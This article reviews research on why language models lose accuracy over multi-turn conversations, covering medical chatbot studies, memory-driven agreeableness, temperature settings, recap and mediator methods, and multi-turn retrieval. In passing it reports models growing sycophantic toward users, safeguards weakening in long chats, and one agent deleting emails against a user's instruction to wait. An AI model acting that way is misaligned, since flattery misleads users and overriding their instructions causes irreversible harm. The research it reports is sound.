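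Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a website they trusted. The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and ran conversations in which a language model played the patient:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
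| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. This gives some support to the Windows Central reporter's worry about people abandoning search engines.

Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of cases. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary facts, and in only seven of those 16 did the participant add symptoms later. Participants were also hardly better at choosing among the models' suggestions than if they had picked at random. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with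 39% of those the participants finally listed.

Two participants described the symptoms of the bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A user would see this as unreliability, but the messages weren't identical, so chance may not be the only cause.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now well out of date. Their participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms better or worse. The results still matter for the Microsoft–Salesforce study because all its users were simulated. In Bean and colleagues' study, simulated patients did much better than real people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Laban and colleagues may therefore be right that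 their simulation understates the problem, but a comparison on ten medical scenarios can't show whether it does so for other tasks.

### Diagnosis over several turns

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one turn at a time. In one version, the models were given the question and the possible diagnoses first and told to wait until they had enough information. More than 55% of answers still came within the first two turns.

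These early answers were often worse. On 600 cases from medical exam questions, GPT-5-mini scored 95.5% when it got the whole case in one message, but only 76.5% of its first answers in conversation were right. Its final answers, given after it had received all the evidence, reached 94.8%. Med42-v2-70B, an older model trained for medicine, scored 86.3% with the whole case, 38.5% on its first answers in conversation, and only 68.3% on its final answers.

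The strong models recovered far better here than in the original study, possibly because they only had to choose from a list. For their users, the main risk would be acting on the first answer. Striking evidence, such as a laboratory result, increased that risk. When the result arrived at the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini immediately gave its first answer in 75% of cases, compared with 14% when the result arrived at the fifth.

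In a harder test, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, had 15 models obtain the facts themselves by questioning a simulated patient, then name a diagnosis without a list of options. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower than when the models read the complete record. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% to 32%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 64% to 25%.

The consultations covered only 10 to 37% of the items in the patient's record, depending on the model. Accuracy usually levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. It also depended on how the patient spoke. With the same medical facts, diagnoses were 7 to 8 points less accurate for simulated patients with the least education than for those with the most.

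The best models lost very little performance in the test by Fang and colleagues, where they eventually received every fact. In the test by Mohamed and colleagues, most of the facts never reached the model. The tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that missing facts can do more damage than extra turns.

### When a follow-up question helps

Putting everything in one message works only if the user knows what to include. A doctor's questions bring out facts that a patient would not think to mention, and a chatbot's questions can do the same.

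In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested this with real users. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker built on the company's Gemini model. In the basic version, the user led the conversation, as people do with most consumer chatbots. The other four asked follow-up questions to get more information. All four were more accurate than the basic version, by an average of about 28%. Letting the model choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the standard ones that doctors learn.

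For 517 participants, Breda and colleagues also compared the checker's list of likely diagnoses with lists from clinicians who had read the same conversation. The checker's top five were significantly more likely than the clinicians' lists to include the diagnosis the participant had received from a healthcare provider (odds ratio 2.56). The clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so this doesn't show that the checker is better than a medical appointment. The researchers relied on participants to report their diagnoses accurately, and someone can't tell from a list of five possible diagnoses whether to go to hospital.

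This result is compatible with the 39% loss in the original study. Extra turns are a poor way to deliver facts the user could have sent together, but they can be worthwhile if they uncover facts the user would have left out.

### Agreeableness and safeguards in long use

Long use adds another risk, because some models become more likely to tell users they are right. Researchers at MIT and Penn State measured this in real conversations for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary queries. Each student had one continuous conversation, with 90 queries on average.

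The researchers then tested five models on ten requests for personal advice from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all ten cases, its users had decided that the person had. A reply counted as overly agreeable if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

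Each model answered without context, with a student's conversation, and with a memory profile, which is a short description of the user drawn from that conversation. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points:

| Model | Overly agreeable without context | With the conversation | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
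| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Four of the five models became more agreeable, but for three of them the user profile had a much larger effect than the conversation. Since memory carries over between chats, starting a new one doesn't necessarily remove the effect. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the details about the user. Artificial conversations containing nothing personal also made three models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points.

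In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who let a model do their thinking over a long period may end up in an echo chamber. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It used requests for personal advice, which have no factual answer, so the results don't show that a chatbot's medical or financial facts become less accurate. The researchers compared replies with and without the accumulated context but did not track how agreeableness grew from day to day. They also built their own memory profiles because they could not access the ones in commercial chatbots, which may work differently.

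Medical tests show how a chatbot's tendency to agree with users could make its answers less accurate. Guo and colleagues suggested diagnoses to models one at a time, using cases that included difficult ones from medical journals. On the difficult journal cases, GPT-5.2 scored 2.3 points lower when it had to keep a correct diagnosis than when it saw all the options together. Its score fell by 29.5 points when it had to keep rejecting wrong suggestions. A worried user who asks about one possible illness after another creates a similar conversation.

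Other people's opinions can also affect a chatbot's advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test that gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, descriptions in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this significantly changed the advice, mostly towards less urgent care.

In an August 2025 blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The company did not say how often this happened. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty.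 Both statements concern harmful replies to people in distress, which is a separate problem from factual errors.

### How well current models answer complete questions

Newer models handle many health questions well when they receive them in one message. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots in July 2026. They asked each question twice, in separate new chats. Physicians judged the replies without knowing which model had written them:

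| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all questions | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| Acceptable answers, low-risk questions | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Acceptable answers, emergencies | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Advice not urgent enough, emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Same practical advice in both chats | 94% | 89% | 85% |

The models did best on routine questions and worst on emergencies, where a mistake could do the most harm. One-third of the questions were emergencies, probably a much larger share than chatbots receive in practice, so the overall scores may understate how well the models handle everyday questions.

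ChatGPT Health did far worse in a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited in *CARE-Bench*. Its advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's design may account for part of this. These rates are not reliable estimates for ordinary use, but they are too high for a user to leave an urgent decision to a chatbot.

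### A procedure for high-stakes questions

Someone with signs of an emergency, such as a sudden severe headache or serious trouble breathing, should call the emergency services without consulting a chatbot first. For other important questions, the evidence supports these steps:

1. Describe the problem briefly and ask what else the chatbot needs to know. Treat any answer it gives at this stage as provisional.
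2. Write one message containing all the facts, including dates, medicines, test results and the exact wording of any documents. Leave out your own theory and other people's reassurances.
3. Send the message in a new chat with memory and personalisation switched off.
4. Send the same message in a second new chat, preferably with another company's model.
5. Compare what the answers tell you to do, ignoring differences in wording.
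6. Identify the claim that your decision depends on, and check it against a primary source or with a professional.

If the two answers recommend incompatible actions, at least one is wrong or the question is missing a fact. Agreement is weaker evidence because a model can make the same mistake twice.

In Xiao and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-5.5 gave 18 unacceptable answers in the first round, but its practical advice differed between rounds on only nine of the 150 questions. Even if all nine were among those 18, the second chat repeated the practical advice from the other nine unacceptable answers. By the same calculation, the second chat repeated the advice from at least 12 of 28 unacceptable answers for Gemini 3.5 Flash and at least 16 of 39 for Grok 4.1.

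In a more extreme example, Harada (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini repeatedly on six urgent scenarios for *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*. Reducing the randomness in its replies raised the agreement between runs from 44% to 91% with one of the prompts, yet every reply still recommended too little urgency. For a sudden severe headache, the model usually advised self-care. The prompts told this small model to respond as a layperson, so the failure rate is weak evidence about normal chatbots, but the results show that repeated answers can agree and still be wrong.

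A second company's model may make different mistakes, but both models could repeat a misconception that is common in their training text. The last step, checking the answer against a source other than a chatbot, therefore matters most. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can still deduct repairs from a deposit, and both chats give the answer that the landlord has missed a 30-day deadline. The tenant should look up the deadline in local law or ask a housing adviser, because both answers are wrong if the deadline is actually 60 days. A link in the chatbot's reply is useful only if the tenant opens it and finds the rule there.

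For a question about a medicine, the primary source might be the leaflet in the package, and a pharmacist can say whether its advice applies to the person taking the medicine. A document can't replace a physical examination if the decision depends on one.

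## What builders can change around the model

A user who pastes a consolidated request into a new chat is doing by hand what software could do automatically. Developers building on another company's model usually can't retrain it, but they control its settings, its standing instructions and the text it receives at each turn. Changing the settings or instructions costs almost nothing but helps little. Changing the text helps much more, but it usually takes extra model calls and can lose information.

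### Temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities before picking one. The temperature, T, sets how strongly the choice favours high scores:

p(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, so in theory the model gives the same reply every time.

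Temperature zero therefore looks like an obvious cure for unreliability. In 2025 Laban and colleagues tested it on 40 instructions from the four right-or-wrong tasks, with 20 runs per setting. They also varied the temperature of the simulated user. These are the unreliability scores, the gap in points between a good run and a bad one:

| Condition | GPT-4o at 1 | GPT-4o at 0 | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 |
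|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 17.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Concatenated | 20.2 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
| Sharded, user at 1 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Sharded, user at 0 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |

Setting the temperature to zero removed most of GPT-4o's unreliability when the prompt was complete. In sharded conversations, unreliability stayed near 30 points even when both the model and the simulated user ran at zero. Real users vary their wording, so the runs with the simulated user at temperature 1 are closer to live use. In those runs, lowering the model's temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability by about a fifth and didn't reduce GPT-4o-mini's.

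The variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and hardware can produce slightly different results for the same calculation. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In a single-turn exchange this affects only one reply, but in a conversation the changed reply stays in the context, the user responds to it, and the next reply starts from a different text. On one run a model might ask how many snowballs Jay makes an hour, and on another it might assume ten and start calculating.

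The risk grows with the number of replies. If each reply had a 5% chance of going differently in a way that matters, the chance of this happening at least once in six replies would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Newer models still get lost at temperature zero. Li and colleagues used that setting throughout their September 2026 tests, and all five models did worse with sharded instructions. Some recent models don't offer the setting. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected requests for temperature zero. Google recommends leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0, according to *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark for invented facts in conversation. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same hallucination rate at zero (60.0%) as at one (59.6%).

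A low temperature is still useful when an application needs consistent replies to single, complete requests, but it doesn't ensure that those replies are correct.

### Telling the model that it may ask

Developers can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. Laban and colleagues added a sentence warning GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. The model's average score on the four right-or-wrong tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Scores rose for code (61.3 to 68.0), database queries (42.3 to 45.2) and arithmetic (67.9 to 68.7), but fell for API calls (65.0 to 59.0).

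Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tried a similar instruction on four newer open models. They wrote 423 conversations about arithmetic, small Python functions and descriptions of data, with one requirement per message. Their simulated user answered the model's questions from the requirements it had not yet revealed. They also tested a recap, in which the software repeated all the user's messages before the final answer. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in success:

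| Model | No change | Told to ask when unsure | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4 | 75.9 | 83.7 |
| Granite 4.1-8B | 59.8 | 81.1 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 4-12B | 50.6 | 45.9 | 63.1 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 81.1 | 76.6 | 85.6 |

The instruction helped Granite greatly, made no difference to Qwen, and made the other two models perform worse. A developer can try a sentence like this in minutes, but should test it on the exact model and task before relying on it. The models in this experiment were small, so the results don't show how the largest current models respond.

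### Repeating the user's requirements

The recap worked on all four models, so it is more dependable than the instruction to ask. Laban and colleagues had already tested recap in 2025, along with a method called snowball, in which the software repeats all earlier user messages at every turn. Their snowball prompt listed the earlier messages as bullet points under "Just to reiterate" and then gave the new one.

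The share of the loss that each method recovers is:

Share recovered = (score with the method − sharded score) / (full score − sharded score)

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Sharded score | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Snowball score | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Recap score | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Share recovered by snowball | 18% | 31% |
| Share recovered by recap | 52% | 44% |

Laban and colleagues write that snowball can make up 15–20% of the loss. That fits GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini recovered nearly a third.

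Recap did better but is hard to use in a live product, because the software would have to identify the user's last message. The recap message in the 2025 experiment also said that the model's earlier answers were wrong, which an application usually can't determine. An application with a clear finishing point could come closer to using recap, such as a travel site where users press a "build my itinerary" button when they have finished listing requirements.

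Snowball needs no such signal, but its prompts grow quickly. In a conversation of n messages, the software repeats earlier messages n(n − 1)/2 times in total, or 10 times for five messages and 190 for twenty. Repeating short summaries instead of full messages can keep the prompts smaller. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) introduces a snowball for coding assistants that repeats one summary line per earlier request. It also introduces a verification step that allows at most one retry per turn, so a developer can limit the extra computation in advance.

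Both methods leave the model's old replies in the context. That probably explains much of the remaining loss, since GPT-4o did far better with the same list in a fresh chat.

### Dropping or shortening the model's replies

If the model's earlier replies cause trouble, the software can leave them out of the next prompt. This takes no extra model call and makes the prompt shorter. Replacing them with a neutral word gave a small average gain on the original study's tasks, helping with API calls but hurting code.

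Huang and colleagues tested several ways of trimming the history in real conversations. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered recorded user messages. Another model, GPT-5, then compared each answer with one based on the full history:

| What the model saw besides the new message | Quality compared with full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
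| Only the last exchange | Often about the same |
| Only the user's messages | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The summaries also made answers about 25% shorter, because models repeated less of what they had already said. The trimmed histories used roughly an eighth as much text as the full ones. A budget of 5,000 tokens covered four to six eight-round conversations with trimmed histories, but only one with the full history.

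Trimming works in ordinary chats partly because many messages don't depend on what came before. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of user messages as self-contained. Other messages make no sense without a particular earlier reply. In one chat, a user asked for citations and later complained that the second one wasn't working, and the model can't identify that citation without the old reply.

The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the replies. It weighs the likely benefit against the length of the history:

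Score = P(full history gives the better answer) − λ × (length of the old replies / average length)

The software keeps the replies if the score reaches a threshold, and the developer sets λ to reflect how much cost matters. On GPT-5.2 this kept over 99% of the performance while using 87% of the tokens. That is a modest saving for an extra component, so the one-sentence summaries look better to try first.

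GPT-5 judged which answer was better without checking against a known solution. Its judgments matched human ones at least 90% of the time, but a test would be better evidence of whether a program or calculation is correct. For code, a reasonable compromise is to keep the latest version of the program and drop the discussion around it, though Huang and colleagues did not test that.

### Summarising long sessions

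Huang and colleagues report that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor automatically discard old tool results and reasoning or summarise early turns when the context fills up. This keeps a long session going, but it does little for a user whose conversation goes wrong in the first few messages. Most conversations in the original study were far too short to trigger such a summary.

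Automatic summaries can also drop the user's restrictions. In one case, an agent deleted emails after its summary left out the instruction to wait. Huang and colleagues suggest that software should select what to keep by relevance, without waiting for the conversation to reach a length limit. It could store a short note about each turn and load the full text only when a new message refers to that turn.

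Salesforce's *5 Ways to Minimize Context Rot in Enterprise Agentforce Agents* recommends storing key facts outside the conversation. Agentforce, the company's product for building customer-service agents, has "context variables" that last for the whole session. Developers can use them to store the customer's intent, the account number, a case summary and the result of the last action.

The main advantage of a variable is that the software can overwrite it. In Salesforce's example, a customer wants to cancel a subscription, then decides to pause it, then asks about the options. The agent may act on the wrong message if it relies on the chat history, which contains all three, while a variable holds only the current intent. The company gives no measurements to support this advice and is promoting its own product, but the advice fits the Intent-Eval results, in which models often used requirements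 that the user had withdrawn.

### Rewriting the request before the model answers

A summary written for storage can still leave the model to work out what the user wants. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, from February 2026, proposes doing that in a separate step, where a "mediator" reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The "assistant" then answers that request without seeing the original conversation.

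The mediator follows the rules that made rewrites much better than plain summaries. To produce these rules, the researchers needed only five pairs for each kind of task and did not retrain any model. Each pair contained a failed conversation and a single prompt that succeeded. In a live product, the pairs could come from users who rephrased a request until it worked.

All three models improved on all four tasks. Each cell gives the sharded score without and with the mediator:

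| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 51.4 → 66.9 | 39.4 → 69.1 | 78.4 → 86.1 |
| Database queries | 52.5 → 65.3 | 49.4 → 64.5 | 43.6 → 67.3 |
| API calls | 45.5 → 85.7 | 35.6 → 76.2 | 42.3 → 88.0 |
| Arithmetic | 64.9 → 77.7 | 69.6 → 80.6 | 78.8 → 86.3 |

Scores on API calls rose by at least 40 points with every model. Results also became more consistent, as the gap between the best and worst of five runs shrank by 14 to 17 points on average.

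Storing facts without rewriting the request helped much less. Mem0, a tool that saves facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, raised GPT-4o-mini's average by 2.9 points, compared with 20.3 for the mediator. Putting the raw example pairs into the mediator's prompt worked about as well as the refined rules but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

The main drawback is that each answer requires a second model call, which also makes the user wait longer. Rewriting errors are also hard to notice because the assistant never receives the user's own words. An application could reduce this risk by showing the user the rewritten request.

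### Can a bigger model solve the problem?

The researchers behind the mediator argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone. They split a model's task into working out the user's intent and carrying it out:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The researchers argue that a larger model gets better at carrying out a known intent but can't recover information that the user left out. When the user could have meant several things, the model responds with what an average user would probably want. A mediator can do better if it has information about how this particular user tends to express things.

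The argument is sound for the early turns, when the user hasn't yet supplied the facts. It doesn't explain why models still fail at the end of a sharded conversation, when every requirement is in the context. The same models do well when they receive those requirements as a list. The mediator was also a language model that read the same conversation with a few general rules and had no private knowledge of the user. A better-trained model could learn to follow such rules itself.

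The researchers support their claim by saying that models of all sizes suffered a similar "degradation" of about 60% in the original study. The average loss was 39%, so 60% is close to the share of performance the models kept. The loss was similar across models, but that shows only that the models of early 2025 had not solved the problem.

Later evidence is mixed. GPT-5.2 lost more performance than GPT-4o-mini in the mediator experiment, which supports the researchers' argument. But The Decoder reported a smaller average loss for models from GPT-5 onward, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) calls this kind of failure "largely closeable", based on the results of a training method. Developers who can't retrain a model still have good reason to use a mediator, but they may need it less as models improve.

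### Resetting only when the model seems confused

A mediator that runs at every turn costs money even when a conversation is going well. ERGO, software by Khalid and colleagues, rewrites the user's messages and restarts the conversation only when the model's uncertainty about its next tokens rises sharply. Each reset takes two extra model calls, one to rewrite the request and one to answer it.

The developer has to decide how large a rise in uncertainty should trigger a reset. Khalid and colleagues ran each model on about 80 turns from arithmetic problems outside the test set and recorded how much its uncertainty rose between replies. They set a threshold that only the larger rises would exceed. GPT-4o's threshold was ten times as high as that of Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer can't copy the threshold from one model to another.

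The reported gains are hard to reconcile with how rarely the software intervened. GPT-4o had about one reset per 51 shards, and a task had about six shards, so at most 12% of its conversations could have included a reset. The resets could have raised the average score by only 12 points, even if every one had turned a total failure into a perfect result. The average rose by 24 points, from 51.4 to 75.6 over five tasks. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini show the same mismatch. Because the sharded scores came from the original study, differences between the two set-ups may account for much of the gain.

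A side experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence about timing because it compared three reset schedules in the same set-up. On API calls, resets triggered by uncertainty raised scores by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets after every five shards and 4.5 for random resets, even though the latter two schedules reset more often. On database queries, the uncertainty trigger raised scores by 40 points and the fixed schedule by 26, but the trigger also caused more than twice as many resets. Each test used only 50 questions.

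With the threshold at zero, the model reset most often, which gave it the most chances to lose a detail in a rewrite. It did no better than with the chosen threshold, and on some tasks it did worse.

ERGO also needs access to the model's token probabilities. OpenAI's interface gave the researchers probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which made the estimates less precise. If a provider offers no probabilities, a developer could reset the conversation on a fixed schedule or when the user rejects an answer.

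### Knowing when to ask

Rewriting can't supply a fact that the user hasn't mentioned, so the software has to detect that the request is incomplete and ask for the missing information. Kamiński and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify when to ask.

The researchers labelled each point in their conversations as incomplete until the user had supplied everything needed for the answer. In 21% of the conversations the user supplied everything early, so a detector could not rely only on counting messages. They then trained a classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the conversation. When the classifier labelled a request incomplete, the software prompted the model to ask one question about the most important missing requirement.

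The detector worked fairly well. Between 74% and 88% of its questions came while the request really was incomplete, compared with 54% to 58% for questions at random times. It caught 68% to 90% of the incomplete turns. The experiment also compared it with a perfect detector and with software that kept asking until the user had nothing left to reveal. These are the percentages of successful conversations:

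| Model | No added questions | Trained detector | Perfect detector | Random timing | Ask until nothing is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 51.0 | 82.0 |
| Granite 4.1-8B | 59.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 53.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 4-12B | 50.6 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 75.4 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 81.1 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 58.4 | 91.5 |

The detector clearly helped Granite and Gemma and clearly hurt Qwen. Ministral's small gain could be due to chance. Recap did better than the detector with all four models, though only barely with Ministral.

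Adding questions at random times, but as often as the detector did, lowered success by 6 to 25 points compared with adding none. A likely reason is that a question asked too late takes the place of an answer the model could already have given.

Even perfect detection did not help Qwen, so spotting the gap is not enough if the model doesn't use the user's answer properly. The detector reduced premature answers, from 94% to 23% of cases for Gemma, for example. Yet conversations that still had a premature answer succeeded about as often as those without one, because the models revised their answers when more facts arrived. This conflicts with the original study, which found a strong link between early answers and low scores, and suggests that an early guess does harm only if the model doesn't revise it.

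With every model, asking questions until the user had nothing left to add worked better than the other three ways of timing them, but a real application can't know when a user has reached that point. The simulated user also never became impatient or misunderstood a question. Real users often expect a provisional answer right away, as the mediator researchers point out, and may leave if they get a string of questions instead.

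Developers may not need access to a model's internals to detect when a user has said enough. A simple classifier that used only the words in the user's messages scored 0.79, compared with 0.79 to 0.81 for detectors that used the internals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier has to be trained on conversations, though. Classifiers trained on single questions signaled that the user had said enough one or two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations.

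### A loop that keeps a list of requirements

A developer can combine the more successful measures by storing the requirements separately and building a new prompt for each answer:

```
goal = none
requirements = []        # only those still in force
kept_draft = none        # only what the user wants to keep
last_reply = none
questions_in_a_row = 0

for each user message:
    changes = find_changes(message, last_reply, requirements)
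    apply changes to goal, requirements and kept_draft
                         # add, overwrite or delete

    gap = most_important_missing_fact(goal, requirements)

    if gap exists and questions_in_a_row < 2:
        last_reply = one short question about gap
        questions_in_a_row = questions_in_a_row + 1
    else:
        prompt = goal + requirements + kept_draft + source_files
        if gap exists:
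            prompt = prompt + "State what you assume about: " + gap
        last_reply = fresh_model_call(prompt)    # no chat history
        questions_in_a_row = 0

    show last_reply and requirements to the user
```

In the dinner-party example, the host first asks for a three-course menu. The software has no guest count, so it requests one. The host says six, one of them vegan, and the software adds both facts to the list. The model writes a menu that includes a baked dish. When the host mentions that the oven is broken, the software adds "no dishes that need an oven" to the list and requests a new menu. The old menu isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy the baked dish from it. If the host likes the soup, the software saves it in `kept_draft`. If the party grows to eight, the software overwrites the guest count.

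The step that finds changes needs the model's last reply as input because users write things like "yes" or "the second one". It should write out in full what the user meant, so that the list makes sense without the conversation. It should add the model's suggestions only if the user accepts them.

The limit of two questions is a starting point. An application that books surgery should probably ask more questions than one that suggests recipes. Once the software reaches the limit, the model answers anyway and states its assumption, which the user can correct.

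A simple version uses one model call to update the list of requirements and check it for gaps, and another to write the answer. The prompt for the answer grows with the number of requirements rather than the length of the chat, so in long conversations the shorter prompt offsets part of the extra cost.

A mistake in the list is the greatest danger, because the model that writes the answer has no conversation history to check it against. Users should be able to see and edit the list. The software should also keep the full transcript outside the prompt, so it can rebuild the list if something goes wrong. GPT-5.1 became worse at stating what users wanted after they had switched tasks, so the software could ask users to confirm which requirements still apply after a switch.

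The loop suits tasks with a definite product, such as a query, a booking or a document, better than open-ended discussion, where the user may want to talk about what the model said earlier. No published experiment has tested this exact combination, so developers should compare it with an ordinary chat history on their own tasks. Salesforce advises measuring success separately for long conversations, because an overall average can hide a decline in them.

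## Assistants that search documents or use tools

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of texts and gives the model the passages it finds to answer from. In a conversation, the search query has to come from the user's messages. A message such as "and the state is where that station transmits" makes sense to someone who has followed the chat, but it is a poor search query. Agents that act with tools can also take dozens of steps toward a goal the user has already changed.

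### Splitting questions that need a search

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, published in September 2026, Pranav Handa and Ariful Azad adapted the Microsoft–Salesforce experiment to RAG. They took 750 questions that require facts from several documents, cut each into clues, and had a simulated user reveal one clue per message. Ten models answered using seven search methods, and also without any documents, for a total of 1.5 million simulated conversations.

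In one conversation, the user wanted the start date of the Real Housewives series from the largest city in the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. The station is in Georgia, so the answer is October 7, 2008, when the Atlanta series began. The user gave these details over several messages, but the software searched with only the latest one. The user first asked when "a certain series" started, and the search returned passages about a Chinese film and a temple. Once the user named the franchise, the search found the New York and Atlanta series, and the model gave the New York date. The next message mentioned only "the largest city of the state", and the search returned the same useless passages as it had for the first message. The model reached the right answer after the user mentioned WEKL.

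Handa and Azad scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of words in the correct answer that the model gave. As in the original study, only the best attempt in each conversation counted.

The average score was 43.6 when the user gave the complete question. When the user revealed the clues one by one, the average fell to 38.5 (a loss of 11.7%) if the software searched with all the user's messages so far, and to 36.5 (a loss of 16.3%) if it searched with only the latest message. The tasks are too different from the original study's to compare these losses directly with its much larger 39%. Without documents, the average fell from 23.0 to 19.0, so access to documents raised scores but didn't remove the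 loss.

Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 points with the complete question to 19.7 when the software searched with the whole conversation history. Good runs scored only 1.9 points lower, while bad runs scored 8.2 points lower. Without documents, good and bad runs both fell by about 4 points and unreliability hardly changed. Small changes in wording can change what a search finds, which probably explains the difference. In one set of 15 conversations, the simulated user expressed the same clue in 11 different ways.

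### Losses from rephrasing and from spreading over turns

The concatenated condition, with all the clues listed in one message, makes it possible to split the loss in two:

Full − sharded = (full − concatenated) + (concatenated − sharded)

The difference between full and concatenated scores shows how much rephrasing the question as clues lowers performance, and the difference between concatenated and sharded scores shows the further effect of spreading those clues over turns.

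Results with BM25, a standard keyword search method, show why the split is useful. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Models using it scored 36.5 with the complete question and 24.8 with the list, so rephrasing lowered the score by 11.7 points. (The match with the 11.7% average loss is a coincidence.) When the clues arrived one at a time, the score was 30.0, 5.2 points better than with the list, so the overall loss was 6.5 points.

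The passages that BM25 found explain most of this. When it searched with the complete question, its top five results contained 45.6% of the passages needed for the answer. When it searched with the list, they contained only 18.6%, probably because phrases like "I'm trying to find out" and "it's related to" match irrelevant text. In a conversation, the software searched again after every message, and the searches together found 35.3% of the needed passages.

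This table gives the same split for each search method, with the user's whole history as the query. A negative number is a gain:

| Search method | Score with complete question | Lost to rephrasing | Lost to spreading over turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| RAPTOR | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
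| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| No documents | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Dense search looks for passages similar in meaning to the query, and RAPTOR looks for similar summaries as well as passages. The other four methods search a graph that links the people, places and things mentioned in the documents.

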